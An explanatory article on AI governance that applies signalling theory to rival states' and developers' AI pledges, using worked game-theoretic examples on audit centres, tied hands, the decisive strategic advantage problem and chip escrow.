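# Costly and cheap commitments in international AI governance

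## What makes a commitment cheap or costly

International AI governance is the loose collection of treaties, summit declarations, company policies and informal understandings through which governments and AI developers try to limit the dangers of AI across borders. No world authority enforces most of it, so it rests largely on promises, such as testing powerful systems before release or keeping people in charge of weapons. Each party has to judge whether the others mean what they promise and will still act on it once it becomes inconvenient. A government that misjudges a rival's pledge may slow down while the rival does not, or race against a threat that does not exist. Economists studied the general problem in job markets in the 1970s, political scientists applied their work to military crises, and writers on AI policy have borrowed terms from both.

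In November 2026 President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed the agreement to CNBC. It appears in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. A signed declaration with the same wording would look more solemn, but signing it would not by itself add inspections or penalties.

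Helping to build a shared data centre for verifying an AI agreement would be a costly commitment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one that rival states would trust jointly. Each state would keep a register of what its AI chips had done, and a verifier would re-run part of that declared work in the shared data centre to check the register. Every party would have to be confident that the data centre leaked no secrets from the work being checked, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. A government that helped to build it would spend money, open part of a sensitive industry to a rival, and make its own cheating easier to catch.

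### The basic terms

A commitment is a declared course of action that its maker would find costly or impossible to abandon. Governments and companies use the word more loosely, for almost any pledge, as does *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI. The study defines a commitment as credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it, so credibility depends on their beliefs rather than on the maker's sincerity. Game theorists use a stricter definition, under which a commitment is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes.

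Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make or to break. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. The Trump–Xi understanding, as publicly known, comes close to being all three.

A cheap commitment can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a worker whose employer cannot tell whether a demanding job or an easy one would suit her. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Two governments that both dread a war started by a faulty machine have similarly little reason to mislead each other, but they do have a reason if each hopes the other will slow down first.

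A costly signal is a statement or act that can gain credibility from what the sender loses, now or later. The best-known treatment for AI is *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. This definition is narrower than their list of examples, some of which involve losses the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

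### Revealing intentions and changing incentives

A cost can make a promise believable in two ways. It can reveal a government's intentions to its rival, if the government accepts a cost that an insincere one would refuse. It can also change the government's incentives, by making a breach so unattractive that even an insincere government would keep its word. In the second case, the rival does not need to know what the government wants.

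Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, set out the two standard ways leaders can make a commitment costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive from the start, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage they will suffer if they don't follow through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this paper with clearing up confusion between signalling and commitment. This could suggest, perhaps too simply, that sinking costs reveals a leader's interests while tying hands binds the leader to act.

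A commitment that is costly to break can be credible without revealing the preferences of whoever makes it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender that may or may not care enough about a disputed object to fight for it, and that can stake its reputation on a threat to fight. Sometimes the audience cost, meaning the reputation lost by retreating, deters a defender that would not fight from making the threat. Only a resolved defender then makes it, so the threat reveals resolve. But if the audience cost is large enough, even a defender that cares less about the object would rather fight than retreat. Both types then make the same threat, so the challenger learns nothing about the defender's preferences, even though the defender will fight.

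Martin's survey of research on treaties describes cases that point each way. Jana von Stein studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states give up certain currency restrictions. She found that it filtered out states that would have struggled to comply, and that signing put little extra constraint on those that joined. Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment responded to bilateral investment treaties only when both states had ratified them, not when they had merely signed, which suggests that investors cared more about the obligation than the gesture of signing.

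The distinction matters for AI because intentions can change quickly. What a rival learns about one administration's intentions may be out of date after an election, but a penalty that is still in force also gives the next administration a reason to comply.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms left gaps. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) fills them by classifying costs according to whether the promiser incurs them now or later, and whether they depend on what the promiser goes on to do. This gives four kinds of cost, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found AI examples of each.

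| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI examples from the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms; large investments in testbeds |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | Public commitments to test and evaluate models; votes in multilateral bodies |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting tools for chips in data centres |
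| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers it | Investment in more interpretable models; alternative design principles |

Only some of these costs change the incentive to break a promise. Suppose keeping a promise is worth *b* to its maker and breaking it is worth a larger amount, *a*, so the temptation to break it is *a* − *b*. A sunk cost of *k* lowers both values by *k* and leaves the temptation unchanged. An installment cost does the same if the promiser cannot escape paying it. When the promiser ties its hands, only the value of breaking the promise falls, to *a* − *k*, so the promise holds once *k* exceeds *a* − *b*. A fully reducible cost has the same effect, because the promiser has already paid *k* and gets it back only by keeping its word.

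In practice, tying hands works only if someone is willing and able to impose the threatened penalty. With a reducible cost, the promiser has already paid the money, so the incentive to keep the promise does not depend on voters or foreign governments wanting to punish anyone, as Patell and Guest note.

Some of the CSET examples do not fit their categories well. Interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect, require research spending that a developer may recover through easier debugging or customers who are more willing to buy. But if the developer would recover the money just as well after breaking its safety promise, the expense is an ordinary investment and does not make the promise more credible. Licensing rules also fit poorly as a sunk cost, because a legislature can repeal them and firms keep paying to comply for as long as they last.

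According to Quek, most real signals mix several kinds of cost. His example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend the host. Construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. He estimates upkeep at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, compared with a total of $384 million for building weapons storage inside existing airbases. He adds that announcing a base incurs no sunk cost until construction begins.

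He also separates installment costs that the payer cannot escape from those it could stop paying. Escapable costs need support from another device, such as a penalty for stopping. Chip accounting and continuing verification look escapable by this test, since a government could stop them in a crisis.

The shared data centre can be analysed the same way. Building it is a sunk cost and staffing it is an installment cost. Neither makes cheating less attractive. The higher chance of detection could, but only if detection brings a consequence that the cheater wants to avoid.

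### Public pledges that cost something, and expenses that prove nothing

Whether a pledge is cheap talk can depend on who hears it, even when the wording is the same. Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk, but they treat a public vow as a way of tying hands, because people at home and abroad can hold the government to it.

Sawada and colleagues cite research consistent with the existence of audience costs, but describe weaker evidence that these costs are usually large enough to change behaviour. Audience costs also depend on the audience being able to recognise a breach. The Trump–Xi understanding makes this difficult because neither government has defined what human involvement requires. An officer who approves a machine's targets every few seconds might be complying with the understanding or violating it, and a leader accused of breaking the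 promise could always dispute what it meant.

The opposite error is to treat expense as proof of sincerity. Writing about corporate environmental claims, *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts net-zero pledges, which cost a company almost nothing, with retrofitted factories and other spending it cannot recover. This is a sensible first distinction, but the paper traces its argument to the economist Michael Spence, who held that a signal must be harder to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Unrecoverable spending meets that condition only if insincere actors would have refused to make it.

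With powerful AI, aggressive states might willingly bear sunk costs meant to signal benign intentions. Patell and Guest consider a state on course for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. Whether its plans are benign or aggressive, such a state wants its rivals not to attack before it gains that advantage. An aggressive state has even more to gain from being left alone, so it will bear any sunk cost that a benign state would.

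Part of the confusion comes from treating "sunk", "irreversible" and "binding" as synonyms. A cost is sunk if the payer cannot recover it whatever happens. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it. A commitment is binding if its maker would now do worse by breaking it than by keeping it, or cannot break it at all. Any of these can occur without the others. A government that spends a billion dollars on a testing centre and closes it two years later has sunk the cost but reversed the policy. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, has taken an irreversible step at almost no expense, and can still keep its next model secret. A contract with a heavy penalty for breach can bind both parties before either has spent anything, and they can still cancel it by agreement.

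Some commitments also bind more strongly than others. Martin calls international institutions "weak commitment" devices, strong enough to bind some members but not others, and cites a finding that states break their alliance obligations in wartime about a quarter of the time. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways to make a commitment binding. An inspection agreement could use all four, while a speech relies only on reputation.

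### States and developers as promisers

Most promises about AI safety come from states and from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Breaking a promise harms states and developers in different ways.

A state that breaks a commitment has most to fear from rivals, who can retaliate, abandon the agreement or refuse the next one. Voters are a less certain check. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country appeared to gain by it. Investors can sell a government's bonds, but they have little reason to do so over a broken AI pledge. International courts are weaker still, since the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. Domestic courts can hold a government to its own statutes, which is one reason to prefer a commitment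 written into law to one made in a speech.

Rivals mostly make it more expensive for a developer to keep a promise. If one company delays a model for further tests, its competitors take the customers, and they may be pleased to see it break a pledge that makes their own conduct look careless. Voters can punish the company only through legislators and regulators. Investors can punish it directly, though they may object more to an expensive delay than to a quietly abandoned policy. Courts can enforce its contracts, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers, but a general aspiration to build AI responsibly contains little that a judge could enforce. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, so a foreign ministry may misjudge what a company has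 put at stake.

Developers can also escape a commitment by revising it, which a state bound by treaty usually cannot do alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that the laboratories write their own voluntary commitments, define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the commitments unilaterally. A company can therefore amend a promise it would otherwise have to break, and its critics then have to explain why a permitted revision deserves the same anger as a breach.

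Foreign governments may not distinguish a developer's promises from those of its government. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival with this view will discount a developer's pledge that it thinks Washington could override, and a pledge from Washington that it thinks the companies could ignore.

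## What signalling theory says about promises between rivals

A government decides whether to act on a rival's pledge based on what it thinks the rival wants, which the rival knows better than anyone else. Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, studies such situations. Its models have a sender, who has private information, and a receiver, who sees only what the sender says or does before acting. The sender's hidden preferences are its *type*. Here the types are a sincere government, which wants to honour its pledge, and an insincere one, which would break it if it would gain by doing so. Theorists look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, the two types act differently, so the receiver can infer the type from the act. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike, so the receiver learns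 nothing about which type it faces.

### When words alone can inform

If the sender and receiver of a message want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In a zero-sum game, where one side loses whatever the other gains, talk leaves both exactly as well off as meaningless noise would. Rival AI powers are probably somewhere between these extremes, since each would like to be ahead but neither wants a catastrophe.

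Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled cases in which the two sides' interests partly overlap. A sender observes a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. Suppose the number is the danger of a government's newest AI system, and the government would like its rival to be a little more cautious than the facts warrant. An exact report cannot be credible, because if the rival subtracts a fixed amount to correct for exaggeration, the government will add the same amount to its report. But the government can still convey something by reporting only which of several ranges the number falls in. Farrell and Rabin explain that the government could then exaggerate only by naming a higher range, which may make the rival more cautious than the government wants.

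Suppose, for illustration, that danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the rival's response and the response that side wanted. If the government wants the rival to respond as though the danger were 0.1 higher than it is, the most it can convey is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The rival responds to "low" as though the danger were 0.15 and to "high" as though it were 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A government that observes exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the words. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low" and above 0.3 it prefers to say "high", so it reports truthfully. If the bias shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the government can distinguish up to seven ranges, but if it grows to 0.25 or more, the government's words convey nothing about the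 danger.

Even when talk could inform the receiver, another equilibrium always exists in which the receiver ignores it, so the sender has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this "babbling" equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They think listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

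Farrell and Rabin use two tests for promises, which concern the speaker's own future conduct. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. With the payoffs they use for two standard games, a promise to cooperate can fail one test or both.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
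|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 each | 9 each |
| Only one cooperates | 5 for the cooperator, 8 for the other | 0 for the cooperator, 8 for the other |
| Neither cooperates | 6 each | 7 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and wants the other to cooperate regardless of its own plans. In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because a player who expects the other to cooperate gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. It is still not self-signalling, because a player who plans to defect gets 8 if the other trusts the promise and 7 if not. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that talk would achieve nothing in the stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talk would achieve a good deal.

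The value of an unenforced promise to pause AI development depends on what each government would do if the other complied. If each would also comply, the promise may help them coordinate, though both have reason to doubt it. If each would rather break the pause while the other complies, the promise gives neither government any information about what the other will do.

Known adversaries can also learn from each other's words. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a model by Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits to caring less about one issue gives up its chance of concessions there, and this loss makes its claim about the other issue believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin more believable. *The Scope of Demands*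 develops the general argument, challenging an earlier model by Fearon in which adversaries learned nothing from costless demands.

### Fearon's two signals

When words alone are not believed, a sender can try adding a cost. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that states could make commitments believable by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). Fearon modelled this device and its main alternative, sinking costs, with the same kind of game. In the game, a state has an interest in something, such as territory, and only its leader knows how strong that interest is. The leader can send a costly signal. A potential challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the leader chooses whether to fight or give way.

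Tying hands, unlike sinking costs, gives a leader a new reason to fight once challenged, but in Fearon's equilibria leaders never bluff with either signal. Yoder explains why they don't bluff by tying their hands. A resolved leader doesn't expect to back down, and so expects to lose nothing by staking a huge amount on standing firm. If resolved leaders all stake as much as they can, a modest stake looks like weakness, and a bluffer must stake just as much or send no signal. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

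Fearon noted the puzzle that this logic does not seem to stop bluffing in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, suggests that one reason may be that real signals mix the two mechanisms. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing is possible in a model with both effects.

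Pure sunk costs may hardly exist outside theory. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. States mostly spend money on things they can use. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, shows that such spending can be a better signal than tied hands because it leaves the state stronger if deterrence fails. An audit centre could provide a similar hedge to some extent, since trained inspectors and testing equipment would remain useful at home if an agreement collapsed. But an insincere government could use them too, and the more useful they are to it, the less its willingness to pay for them would reveal about its intentions.

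### Promising not to do harm

Fearon's leader wants to look willing to fight. A government that promises restraint on AI wants instead to convince a rival that it will not do harm, which theorists call reassurance. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder than showing resolve. A resolved state loses nothing by making threats, but the usual ways of reassuring a rival, such as cutting forces or accepting an arms agreement that favours the other side, expose even an honest state to danger from the rival or from third parties. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy. A government that slowed its AI work to reassure one competitor would likewise worry about exposing itself to all the others.

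Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance can still succeed, but only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. There can then be a signal that only trustworthy players are willing to send. The paper applies this result to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West.

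Kydd's two-round model makes the condition exact. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and choose again. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A state that defects while the other cooperates gets 1 if it is benign and 2 if it is hostile. A state that cooperates alone gets −1, and if both defect, each gets 0. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, the stakes of that round relative to the second. Trust, *t*, is the probability each state assigns to the other being benign.

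Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, so that each learns the other's type. A hostile state that pretended to be benign would give up α in the first round, whatever its rival did, for an expected gain of 2*t* in the second, when it could exploit a benign rival. It will not pretend if α is greater than 2*t*. A benign state also expects to gain 2*t* in the second round by cooperating in the first, but its expected sacrifice is only α(1 − 2*t*), because it benefits from mutual cooperation if its rival is also benign.

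With trust at 0.2, both types stand to gain 0.4 in the second round. The hostile state loses α by pretending, while the benign state loses 0.6α by cooperating honestly. So if α is between 0.4 and about 0.67, the benign state cooperates and the hostile state does not. If the stakes are lower, hostile states will sometimes pretend, and if they are higher, benign states will not take the risk. When trust is higher, a small first step can reveal nothing about a state's type, because both types take it and hostile states defect later, when more is at stake.

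Kydd concluded that benign states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other. Sceptics point to the "Goldilocks problem", the difficulty of finding a signal that is risky enough to be convincing but not too risky to send. In this version of the model, suitable stakes exist whenever there is any trust at all, but their range becomes very narrow as trust falls. With trust at 0.1, the range runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and two suspicious governments that have to guess each other's payoffs could easily miss it. Yoder and Haynes found that laboratory players cooperated less than the model predicts.

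Signalling theory suggests that rivals begin cooperating on AI with an exchange that a hostile government would be very reluctant to make. Sharing general safety principles is probably too small a step, because a hostile government would readily do it too. Opening every laboratory at once is more than even a well-meaning government would accept.

### A worked example: the audit centre

Suppose a state promises to slow its AI development and pays an amount *c* towards an audit centre, where inspectors can check whether it has kept the promise. Its rival will slow down too if it takes the payment as proof of sincerity. In made-up figures, the rival's slowdown is worth 6 to a sincere state, which fears a reckless race, and 3 to an insincere one, which fears it less.

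If the payment *c* is 4, a sincere state comes out ahead by 2, but an insincere one would lose 1, so it does not pay. Any *c* between 3 and 6 separates the two types in this way. A payment just above 3 is enough, and anything more wastes the sincere state's money. If *c* is below 3, both types would pay, so the payment would not show whether a state is sincere.

Now suppose the slowdown is worth 4 to a sincere state and 10 to an insincere one, which plans to use the time to overtake its rival. No value of *c* can then show that a state is sincere, because an insincere state will match any payment a sincere one would make. Only the insincere state would pay between 4 and 10, so an unusually generous contribution ought to make the rival more suspicious. The state that Patell and Guest describe as on course for a decisive strategic advantage is in the insincere state's position if its intentions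 are aggressive.

The audit centre can still help, through what its inspectors find. Let *g* be what the state gains by breaking its pledge, *q* the probability that inspectors detect the breach, and *p* the penalty if they do. Breaking the pledge is worth *g* − *qp* on average, so the state keeps it when

*q* × *p* ≥ *g*.

In a simple example, a state gains 10 by breaking its pledge and incurs a penalty of 20 if inspectors detect the breach. If they detect one breach in five (*q* = 0.2), the expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the gain, so the pledge is worthless. If better access and equipment raise *q* to 0.7, the expected penalty is 14 and the state keeps its word. The expected penalty equals the gain when *q* is 0.5. Without better detection, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter the breach.

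The building cost, *c*, does not appear in the formula, so a cheap centre that raised *q* to 0.7 would secure the pledge, while an expensive one that left *q* at 0.2 would not. Audits can therefore matter more for the detection they make possible than for the money governments spend on them.

Economists had a version of this idea before it reached international relations. Quek traces the tying of hands to what Michael Spence called a contingent contract, in which the terms a seller offers depend on the buyer being able to observe the product's quality later. One example is a warranty, which is cheap to offer on a good product and expensive on a bad one. Audits also make it harder for a government to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but not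 lie. Inspections move a government towards verifiable disclosure. It can still keep inspectors out of a building, but doing so will make its rival suspicious.

The formula assumes that punishment follows detection. If the rival would act on only half of the breaches that inspectors report, the expected penalty at a *q* of 0.7 falls from 14 to 7, which is less than the gain from cheating. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability *f*, that state also faces an expected penalty, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*) × *p* ≥ *g*. With the figures above, the condition fails if the false-alarm rate exceeds 0.2. However, inspectors who catch a breach early may also deprive the cheat of its gain, in which case a *q* of one third would be enough.

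### Changing governments, divided states and unknown costs

These models usually fix the sender's type at the start, but real governments and their opportunities change. Yoder points out that even a hostile rising power has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because early hostility could provoke others into blocking its rise. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China might have behaved the same way. Cooperation by a state that expects its AI to pull ahead raises the same doubt.

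A penalty that outlasts a change of leader may still be too small if the temptation grows. If a technical breakthrough raised *g* from 10 to 16, an expected penalty of 14 would no longer be enough. The parties would then have to improve detection or agree on a heavier penalty just when one of them had the most to gain from refusing.

Treating a state as a single actor hides another weakness. In the audit example, a finance ministry might pay *c* and a foreign ministry suffer most of *p*, while an AI company collected *g*. The penalty deters cheating only if whoever decides whether to cheat expects to lose more than they gain. If the company would bear only a quarter of the penalty, its expected loss at a *q* of 0.7 would be 3.5, well below the gain of 10. The audience is also divided. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that the same signal from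 a developer can mean different things to its workers, competitors, customers and regulators, and that a signal need not reflect any intention by the sender.

Division within a state can sometimes make its promises more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses firms that make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate. If competition is intense and the changes cost enough, a well-meaning leader can reveal their preferences just by announcing that they will cooperate. Chipmakers that redesigned their products for an inspection regime might play this role in an AI agreement, but they would first have to believe that the agreement was coming.

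The audit example also assumes that the rival knows what the slowdown is worth to each type. Suppose instead that it is worth either 3 or 7 to an insincere state, with equal probability, and that the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If the state pays 5, the rival should raise its estimate that the state is sincere from one half to only two thirds, because half of the insincere states would also have paid.

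A government's motives are hard to read even when everyone can see how much it has spent. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's push into the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. Some of these would worry Washington far more than others, so Beijing has an incentive to stress the less alarming ones. A government that pays for an audit centre might similarly want prestige or a close look at its rival's methods, and either benefit would make its real sacrifice smaller than the amount it spent.

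Detection has a similar problem, because a government responds to what it believes *q* is. If inspectors can catch 70 per cent of breaches but the government thinks they will catch 20 per cent, it will cheat, and the inspectors will probably catch it after the damage is done. To deter cheating, inspectors have to show the government how good they are without revealing how to evade them.

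## Models of a state that must reassure rivals about powerful AI

Inspections deter cheating only while someone can still punish the cheater. Powerful AI might remove that condition, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any punishment its rivals threatened. Its rivals would have to ask, before it gained that advantage, what could make it keep its promises afterwards. Patell and Guest built formal models of this question, with the United States as the state making the promise.

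### War without misunderstanding

The models draw on Powell's (2006) result, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, that two states can go to war even when each knows exactly what the other wants and can do. Suppose they are dividing a stream of benefits, such as the income from a territory, and one of them is growing stronger. War would destroy part of the income, so both would do better with a deal. To prevent a war now, the rising state must offer the declining one at least as much as it could expect from fighting, and some of that offer must be promises about later years. Once the rising state is stronger, it will want to take the promised share back. The declining state foresees this, so it attacks while it still can.

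In the simplest version, war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks whenever

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in one state's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough. This result should reassure nuclear powers only if a later war would be as destructive as an immediate one, as the formula assumes. A state that could win later with almost no destruction would have no reason to leave its rival anything, so a patient rival with any chance of winning today would prefer even a very destructive war to waiting.

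Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that advanced AI makes commitment problems particularly severe. The main penalty for breaking a treaty is the displeasure of other countries, but the first country to develop superintelligence might become more powerful than all of them.

### The game

Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" when it could do so but does not. They recommend that the United States consider demonstrating restraint in its own interest, since a preventive war with a major rival would be extremely damaging to it even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

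In Fearon's game, a defender wants to prove that it will fight, but in theirs, State A, which stands for the United States, wants to prove that it will not trample State B. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, while State B knows only the odds. State A moves first and chooses how costly a signal to send. State B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war, which would end the game. If State B waits, State A acquires powerful AI and a decisive strategic advantage, and then chooses whether to trample State B.

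The payoffs below are for a signal that ties State A's hands, meaning a pledge that State A loses *m* for breaking. Each side loses *w* in a war. Dominating State B is worth V_D to State A if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. State B loses V_B, which is larger than *w*, if State A dominates it.

| Outcome | Restrained State A | Aggressive State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B attacks | −*w* | −*w* | −*w* |
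| State B waits and State A tramples it | −*m* | V_D − *m* | −V_B |
| State B waits and State A refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A penalty that binds without revealing anything

Suppose domination is worth 100 and war brings a loss of 5. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 20, an aggressive state still gains 80 by dominating its rival, so the pledge will not deter it. It will make the pledge anyway, as a restrained state would, so State B cannot use the pledge to tell them apart.

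If the penalty is 100, trampling brings an aggressive state 100 − 100 = 0, which is no better than refraining, and Patell and Guest assume that it then refrains. Both types make the pledge and both keep it whenever

*m* ≥ V_D.

State B can safely wait even though it still does not know which type it faces. The equilibrium also requires State B to attack a state that makes no pledge, which it will do if it takes silence as a sign of aggression.

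A pledge could reveal State A's type only if an aggressive state preferred an immediate war to making the pledge. In the basic game, an aggressive state always prefers to pledge, because it can avoid the war and later keep or break its word, whichever gives it the higher payoff. Keeping its word gives it 0, compared with −5 for a war, so it would still pledge even if the penalty for breaking its word were a million.

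Patell and Guest find one exception. Suppose an aggressive state dreads leaving its advantage unused, because its rival might build powerful AI too, and let this dread cost it *r* if it refrains. It now has three options: war for −5, pledging and trampling for 100 − *m*, or pledging and refraining for −*r*. It will choose war only if the other two are at least as bad, which requires

*m* ≥ V_D + *w* and *r* ≥ *w*,

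or a penalty of at least 105 and a dread of at least 5. With a penalty of 102 and a dread of 10, the aggressive state would pledge, trample its rival and accept a net loss of 2. With a dread of 3, it would keep its pledge as long as the penalty was at least 103.

The exception is narrow, since *r* has to match the cost of a war that might well be nuclear. The penalty then reveals State A's type, and State B attacks if that type is aggressive. A penalty that binds both types keeps the peace. Powell interprets the approach to the Second World War in a similar way, with Britain becoming more willing to fight as it grew more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler.

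### Costs that an aggressive state will gladly pay

Sunk costs do worse than tied hands because, as in the second audit-centre example, the state with worse intentions is willing to pay more. A restrained state would pay up to 5 to avoid a war that would cost it 5. An aggressive state would pay up to 105, because paying avoids the war and also lets it take a prize of 100. Adding the dread *r* does not help, because a state that tramples its rival never suffers that dread.

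Installment costs fail for the same reason, with the same limits of 5 and 105. But a reducible cost of 100 restrains an aggressive state as effectively as a penalty of 100.

### When the rival attacks

Suppose the signal reveals nothing and the penalty is too small to bind. State B then has only its prior estimate of the chance that State A is aggressive. Waiting costs it that chance multiplied by V_B, and war costs it *w*, so it attacks if

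chance of an aggressive type × V_B > *w*.

If State B risks losing 100 by not attacking and would lose 5 by going to war, it attacks once it thinks the chance of losing 100 is above 5 per cent. If it would lose 50 by going to war, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

This calculation assumes that an attack would work. If it had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, State B would suffer the losses of war and might face domination anyway, so the threshold would double from 5 to 10 per cent. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,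 find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless research. But they think one might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI was visibly improving itself very rapidly.

Even a government that State B trusts completely may not be in office when powerful AI arrives. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. If State B thinks there is a chance *p* that a restrained government will turn aggressive or give way to an aggressive one, it holds off only when *p* is no more than *w*/V_B. With the same figures, the limit is one chance in twenty. The problem seems to threaten the pledge that both types keep less than Patell and Guest suggest. A penalty of 100 would restrain the new government too, if it also valued domination at 100. The change undoes the pledge only if the new government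 values domination more, say at 150, or no longer feels the penalty.

The power shift problem is that powerful AI would increase what a state could gain by breaking its commitments and make whatever it had staked on them matter less, so it might well stop feeling the loss. If the American economy grew tenfold, forfeiting a given sum might hurt about as much as losing a tenth of it hurts now. Foreign disapproval matters only while other countries can do something about it. Patell and Guest think some deterrent would remain, since a country might prefer being admired and rich to ruling as a tyrant, but they don't expect this alone to be enough.

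### Escrow and automatic penalties

In an escrow, a third party holds assets until the conditions for returning them are met. The United States could deposit money or equipment and recover it only by honouring its commitment to restraint. The deposit is a reducible cost, and in principle the parties could make it as large as they liked.

One of the three difficulties Patell and Guest raise is when to give the assets back, because an aggressive state could wait for the final repayment and attack the next day. Their most promising answer is to deposit something that its owner can use without ever getting it back. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and train and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the escrow could end a fixed time after American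 AI reached some agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

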